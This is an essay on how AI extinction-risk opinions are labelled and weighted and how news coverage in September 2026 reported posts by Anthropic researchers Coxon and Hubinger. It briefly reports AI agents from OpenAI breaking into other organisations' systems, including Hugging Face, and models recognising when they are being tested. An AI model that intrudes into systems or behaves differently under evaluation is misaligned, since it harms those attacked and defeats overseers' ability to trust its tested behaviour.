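independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, which is only an illustration, the 29 AI experts would be worth about 4.4 independent people and the 88 superforecasters about 4.8. Having three times as many superforecasters would then be a poor reason to give them three times the weight, and the equal average would make more sense than the one weighted by headcount.

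Safety researchers may choose their field because they already think AI is dangerous, but that doesn't show that they are wrong. Epidemiologists may also choose their field because they think epidemics are dangerous, and it would be foolish to ignore them for that reason. However, epidemiologists can regularly check their judgments against real outbreaks, while a researcher who overestimates the risk of extinction may never discover the error.

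People whose views changed after they entered the field are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building neural networks before becoming alarmed, so a prior fear of AI can't explain his choice of career. Zack Korman's views changed in the opposite direction, from worrying about extinction in 2016 to now expecting society to survive. Two people are too few to settle the question.

### From "doomer" to "may be discounted"

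A label such as "doomer" can change how much weight a person's opinion gets without anyone stating a rule, whereas formal rules make that weight explicit. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained on the podcast *No Priors* that well-respected people had done damage by promoting a "doomer narrative".

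Sacks's reason was that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one company's AI improves itself and leaves every rival behind, whereas several companies had models of similar ability. This is a fair argument against people who made that prediction, but not against someone who gives extinction a 10% probability and expects the danger to come from many competing companies, even though the label "doomer" covers both.

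When people use a label in place of an argument, they usually reason roughly as follows, and each step can be wrong: this person is a doomer, doomers are biased, and biased people's opinions may be discounted, so this warning need not be taken seriously.

The first step often relies on a change in what "doomer" means. A person may be a doomer only in the sense of thinking extinction is plausible, but a listener who takes the word to mean someone who thinks extinction is inevitable will find it easier to believe that the person has stopped weighing evidence.

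The second step is circular if the only evidence of bias is the high estimate itself. Someone who reasons this way assumes that the risk is low and concludes that anyone who disagrees must be biased. They could never learn from a warning, because they would dismiss whoever gave it. Better evidence of bias would be independent of the estimate, such as a financial interest, a refusal to consider counterarguments or a record of exaggerated short-term predictions.

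The last step is a mistake because giving an opinion no weight is different from treating it as evidence against the danger. If a person would predict disaster whatever the facts were, a listener should ignore the prediction and keep their earlier estimate, not lower it. Bias also doesn't matter when the listener can check the argument. If Hinton gave a valid proof that a certain safety method fails, the proof would hold however pessimistic he was.

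The six forecasts from Samotsvety show how much excluding people by label can change an average. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 9.7% to 4.4% if the two highest forecasters are removed as doomers, and rises to about 23% if the two lowest are removed as sceptics. In both cases the exclusions would depend on the estimates themselves, and so would partly determine the result. A rule based on something other than the estimate, such as a forecasting record, avoids this problem, though it may still favour one side.

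There appears to be no published experiment on whether calling an AI researcher a "doomer" makes people trust them less. Researchers could easily test this by showing everyone the same warning, randomly describing its author as a doomer, an AI safety researcher or someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and measuring how much readers trust the author and whether their own estimates change. Until then, it is reasonable to suspect, but not established, that the word affects credibility, and the effect may differ between readers who find it insulting and readers who have only seen it used as a neutral description.

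### Whether to use the word

The main argument against the label "doomer" is that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks extinction is 20% likely could revise that estimate within a month if new evidence appeared. But being a doomer sounds like belonging to a group, and changing one's mind then means leaving friends and perhaps admitting defeat to opponents. People who don't share the belief become a rival group. Labels like this may make both sides reason worse, even when nobody intends an insult.

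*Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that the word "doomer" also presents people as a single group, which critics can dismiss as soon as one member makes a bad argument. This matters more for a broad category than for a narrow one, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who says something foolish. The post also argues that a catchy insult will usually beat a complicated philosophical argument in public.

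Most people who fit the description "doomer" did not choose the label, which is another reason for caution. But Liron Shapira calls himself a doomer, and groups sometimes adopt a mocking name until it stops being insulting. For instance, some members of the rationalist community around LessWrong accept being called "rats".

Writers need a short word for people who think there is a substantial probability that AI will cause human extinction, because the full phrase is too long for a headline and tedious to repeat in a long discussion. The article on insider.gr uses "doomers" for people who predict a disastrous outcome from AI, so readers can at least tell whom the word is meant to cover. The article is hardly dismissive of them, since it concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high.

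"AI pessimist" is less insulting and nearly as short, but it misleads in a different way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the expert panel's next survey, which asked about benefits. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects life expectancy in the United States to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than if it is slow. The same panel gave rapid progress a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by then. An expert who held both views would be pessimistic about catastrophe but optimistic about life expectancy.

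A writer discussing one person can usually avoid the problem by giving that person's estimate, which takes no more space than a label and its explanation. A label is more useful for a group, provided the writer says what its members must believe and doesn't hold them responsible for one another's arguments.

### "Sceptic" and "denier"

People who object to the label "doomer" sometimes reason the same way about their opponents. They call someone a sceptic, assume that sceptics haven't studied the arguments or don't want to believe them, and so discount the person's low estimate. This reasoning fails for similar reasons. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are a counterexample, since they spent weeks studying the case for concern and still ended at 0.12%.

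The word "sceptic" also suits the tournament's superforecasters badly, because they treated AI as a priority. Their median estimate was 0.38%, so most of them would fall below a 1% threshold, and many writers would call them sceptics. Yet Hadshar and the Institute report that both superforecasters and experts would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided between existential risks. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons more than AI only in one of two surveys on how to spend $50 billion if nobody were yet working on any of these risks.

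The label "sceptic" can also add weight to an opinion, because it suggests a careful person who waits for evidence. But someone who is certain that extinction is impossible goes further than the evidence allows, and is no more cautious than someone who is certain it will happen. A reader who discounts a doomer's 50% estimate and trusts a sceptic's 0% because of what the two words suggest is judging the estimates by their labels instead of the evidence.

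"Denier" is the harshest of the three. It suggests that people disagree only out of dishonesty or stubbornness, so it leaves even less reason to listen to them than "doomer" does. The label might be fair for someone who denies that AI agents have ever broken into real systems, since the companies themselves have admitted that this happened, but it is unfair to someone who puts extinction at 0.1%, because even the median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the same tournament differed by a factor of eight.

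## Which expert opinions reach the public

Most people never read surveys of AI researchers and learn what experts think from the few who appear in the news. In September 2026 those were mainly Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there. Each wrote only a few sentences about extinction, so their statements are easy to compare with what the coverage attributed to them.

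### The two posts

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The second claim is about what developers believe is possible, and Coxon gave no probability.

Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied within hours. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The "we" refers to those who believe extinction is possible, but the estimate is his own. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that he added in a follow-up that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves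 itself. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, telling Anderson Cooper that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

### Who the headlines said was speaking

Some headlines correctly attributed the estimate to a single researcher, including CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) did too, but it dropped "more than", which turned Hubinger's minimum into an exact figure.

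Others attributed the view to a larger group or to the company. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) is accurate, because several insiders had said that it could. The page description of a second Axios article began "After Anthropic's warning", although Anthropic had issued no warning and declined to comment on the posts. The computer scientist Newport went furthest in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, calling the posters "representatives" of the company and writing that they had declared no interest in stopping. Neither post quoted in the article includes such a statement.

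The choice of verb also matters, because people can only admit or know things that are true. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) has a different page title, "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent", which presents a personal estimate as a fact. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* asks why companies fail to act "despite knowing" that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The article uses "admission" more fairly for Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no adequate plan to control superintelligence, which he is in a good position to know. Senator Bernie Sanders also wrote that the people building AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity".

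The table shows which of Hubinger's qualifications survived in six pieces of coverage.

| Coverage | Whose estimate | Time span | Low risk from present models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Express | Hubinger's, "not an official Anthropic forecast" | Within a decade | Included |
| International Business Times | Hubinger's | Within a decade | Included |
| Common Dreams | Hubinger's | Within a decade | Included |
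| Axios | Hubinger's | "This decade" in the introduction, "next decade" in the quotation | Replaced by the editors' remark that nobody is warning of an imminent threat |
| Los Angeles Times | "Researchers" in the summary, Hubinger's in the article | "This decade" in the summary, "next decade" in the article | Missing |
| Newport | Hubinger's in the quotation, Anthropic's in the headline | Within a decade | Missing |

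The first three show that a short news story can include the qualifications. They are not a representative sample, so they can't show how often journalists left the qualifications out. Some early stories may also have appeared before Hubinger's follow-up.

The *Los Angeles Times* summary combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, which is nearly six years earlier than Hubinger's. Only 4.3 of Hubinger's ten years would have passed by the end of 2030, so if his 10% risk built up at a constant rate, the risk by then would be 1 − 0.9^0.43, or about 4.4%. His estimate would then meet a 5% threshold over the full ten years, but not by the end of 2030. His actual estimate for 2030 could be lower, since the systems he fears don't exist yet, or higher, since he gave only a minimum.

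Omitting the remark about present models doesn't change Hubinger's classification, because his estimate was always about future systems. But the omission may mislead readers about what he fears. Newport, for instance, writes that Hubinger is "likely referring" to today's language models running unsupervised with hacking tools, and proposes that companies stop building such systems. Hubinger said in a follow-up that he meant superintelligence.

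Even an accurate headline may give the number too much authority. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume "10%" is an expert estimate when they hear it from an alignment science lead. This is plausible, but Gold does not test it. Axios, by contrast, reports that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Both interpretations concern the post as company communication, not whether the estimate is reasonable.

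### Why this warning spread

Credentials do not decide which warnings reach the public. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, but Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said similar things before. Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, drew 6.1 million views when he resigned in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic's safeguards team warned in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" and reached about 1 million views in 48 hours.

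The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods and X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so one person can account for several views. The page description of the Associated Press story that Fortune carried was therefore wrong to say that 100 million *people* had seen the posts. The messages also differed more than Lichtenberg suggests. In the quoted line, Leike criticized one company's priorities, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone.

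Still, the gap was at least sixteenfold. Public support from Hubinger and his Anthropic colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton probably helps explain it. Lichtenberg thinks timing mattered more. Public opinion had turned against data centres early in 2026, and by September polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed having one in their area. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to believe the worst of them. The news that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face had also made the audience more receptive.

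Another possible mechanism is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so more people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence either way about whether he was right or more credible than Sharma.

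Some people suspected an organised campaign. Obsolete, a publication about the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a better image. This is a good argument that nobody simply bought the attention, but it can't rule out that supporters helped spread a post people already wanted to share.

### The dispute over Coxon's standing

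After the warning became famous, people began to argue about Coxon, who gave it. Marcus reports that critics, apparently on the political right, spread false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, perhaps taken from an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Someone called him an entry-level employee, which Marcus rejects as absurd because Coxon had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI. A thread on X presented him as a Democratic operative, which Marcus says was done without real evidence. Marcus had little reason to protect Coxon, since in the same article he argues that Coxon is wrong about extinction and apparently calls him "a card-carrying member" of the doomer party.

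The errors also went in the other direction. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes Coxon as alarmed by what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but he had been at Anthropic for four months, and the three years include his time at OpenAI. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect magazine, calls him "a junior researcher" and suggests that he and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". "Junior" is fair for someone three years into a career, but "foot soldier" hardly fits Hubinger, who heads a research team.

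Coxon's financial position is more relevant than his rank. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, and frightening talk about powerful AI could raise the value of that stake too. But he accused OpenAI of failing to take the danger seriously, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to promote the company.

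The same article and Common Dreams both call Coxon a whistleblower. The word usually means someone who reveals wrongdoing they know about from the inside. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared it would under pressure. He mainly revealed what his colleagues believed and how they talked. That is useful, but a reader who sees "whistleblower" may expect secret evidence that a model is about to kill people.

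Marcus complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon is in a position to know from what is outside his expertise. The table is an attempt to do so for some claims in Coxon's posts and interviews.

| What Coxon said | How he could know |
|---|---|
| Colleagues at Anthropic call this period "crunch time" | He heard them say it |
| Senior people express fear in private | He heard some of them say it |
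| Models often recognise when someone is testing them | He saw it in his daily work |
| Many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake | His judgement of former colleagues |
| OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems | Public information |
| AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | A forecast |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | A forecast |

His credentials make him a good witness for the first three claims, but on the last two he is one forecaster among many. Some of his statements mix testimony and forecasting. For example, he told WIRED that "the consensus" is that the next year or two will decide humanity's fate. He can report that colleagues said this, but after four months at a large company he may have heard mostly from people who agreed with one another.

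The attacks on Coxon made the same mistake as the careless headlines, because they judged all his claims together by who he was. His account of conversations at work would have been worth hearing even from an entry-level employee, but his forecast for 2027 would have needed an argument even if he had been the company's chief scientist.

Some journalists recognized the distinction. Axios' editors told readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but thought it reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. The Financial Express noted that no hard data supported the claims. Ball nevertheless finds "remarkably" little questioning of where such claims come from, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball and Marcus may both be right about the coverage as a whole, but neither gives a count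 of stories.

### frominside.ai

Campaigners can also use credentials deliberately. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of advanced AI, publishes video interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies on a website called frominside.ai. The site uses a narrow definition of expertise, employment at an AI company, for publicity. Its name highlights where the speakers have worked, which is the main reason a stranger would listen to them.

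The format avoids one weakness of the Coxon episode, in which the warning depended on one person. Opponents can attack one person's age or politics, but discrediting 12 people is harder. Viewers can also hear each speaker's reasons at length and judge them, which they can't do with a headline that gives a percentage.

However, the series provides almost no information about how common such views are, and the organisers admit that the group is not representative. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had about 16,000 employees on LinkedIn, according to the count of *Pacing the Frontier* signatures. If only 1% of them feared extinction, that would be about 160 people, enough to fill the series 13 times. Someone who wanted to reassure the public could just as easily film a dozen insiders who aren't worried, perhaps including Yann LeCun.

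### Whether a few voices crowd out the profession

The UCL team that ran the 2024 survey of AI researchers argues that confident predictions from a few prominent people drown out the more varied and ordinary concerns of the wider profession. The survey recorded those concerns but did not measure which experts journalists quote.

Some of the coverage from September 2026 fits the charge. The *Los Angeles Times* explainer quotes Coxon, Hubinger and David Krueger, who wants AI development to stop. Its section on why optimists think people are safe names no optimists. The Axios article on Hubinger's post includes warnings from six well-known people and quotes no sceptics. But sceptics had plenty of space elsewhere. Axios quoted LeCun in another article the same day, and other outlets gave LeCun, Marcus and Heidy Khlaaf stories or columns of their own.

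These sceptics are also prominent, so including them only partly rebuts the charge. Coverage could balance worried and unworried experts and still leave out the researcher at an ordinary university whose main concern is misinformation. The examples above suggest that famous voices are more likely to crowd out unknown ones than worried voices are to crowd out sceptical ones.

A content analysis could test both. It would take a random sample of news stories about AI, record each quoted expert's employer, seniority and view of the risk, and compare the totals with a survey of the profession. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a study of British news headlines to support its statement that alarmist coverage often follows existential themes. That study concerns the content of headlines, so it can't replace a count of the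 people quoted.

The comparison would also depend on the survey, so a journalist could have defended saying either that Hubinger's view represents the field or that it doesn't. Hubinger's figure looks fairly typical beside the latest AI Impacts median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment at any time, but extreme beside the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median was 2% by 2050 for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

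### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Another charge is that stories about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. This charge dates back at least to the first wave of public warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a defence of taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Lennard (2026) repeated the charge in The Intercept after Coxon's resignation, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms, and finds it suspicious that AI executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

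Part of this is a claim about motives, which is hard to test. The claim that the public gets distracted is easier to test, and Hoes and Gilardi did so in 2024 in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

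Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Ratings for immediate harms such as bias and misinformation also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

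In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10. After the same allowance, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. If the effect were real, it would be a small version of the distraction that critics fear. But the third experiment, which was larger, repeated the question and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could also explain. In all conditions of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

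This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms. The paper's title is a little stronger than that. Hoes is more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured opinions after a single exposure, while the public in September 2026 saw the same story for weeks.

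They also measured only what people think. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so a story about extinction could displace one about biased software even if every reader cares about both. Nobody in this dispute has measured whether that happens, though it may be the form of the charge that matters most to people who work on present harms.

The politics of the episode gives some reason to doubt that concern about present harms competes with concern about extinction. If Lichtenberg is right that anger about data centres helped Coxon's warning spread, present harms were drawing attention towards extinction. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, is only one example, but he treated the two as parts of a single complaint when he used the warnings to call for a pause on both AI models and data centres.

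The warning's effect on public opinion is harder to determine. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll of 1,300 likely voters, 68% of whom supported pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. The pollster published it on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, so it must have questioned most or all of the voters before they could have heard of him. Support was therefore already high, and the poll is not evidence that he raised it.

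Extinction may not be the most effective subject for a campaign about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that warnings of existential risk have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages work. Ten months later, Coxon's warning about extinction reached a far larger audience than any earlier one. Its reach doesn't refute their argument, because people can share a frightening post without taking further action.
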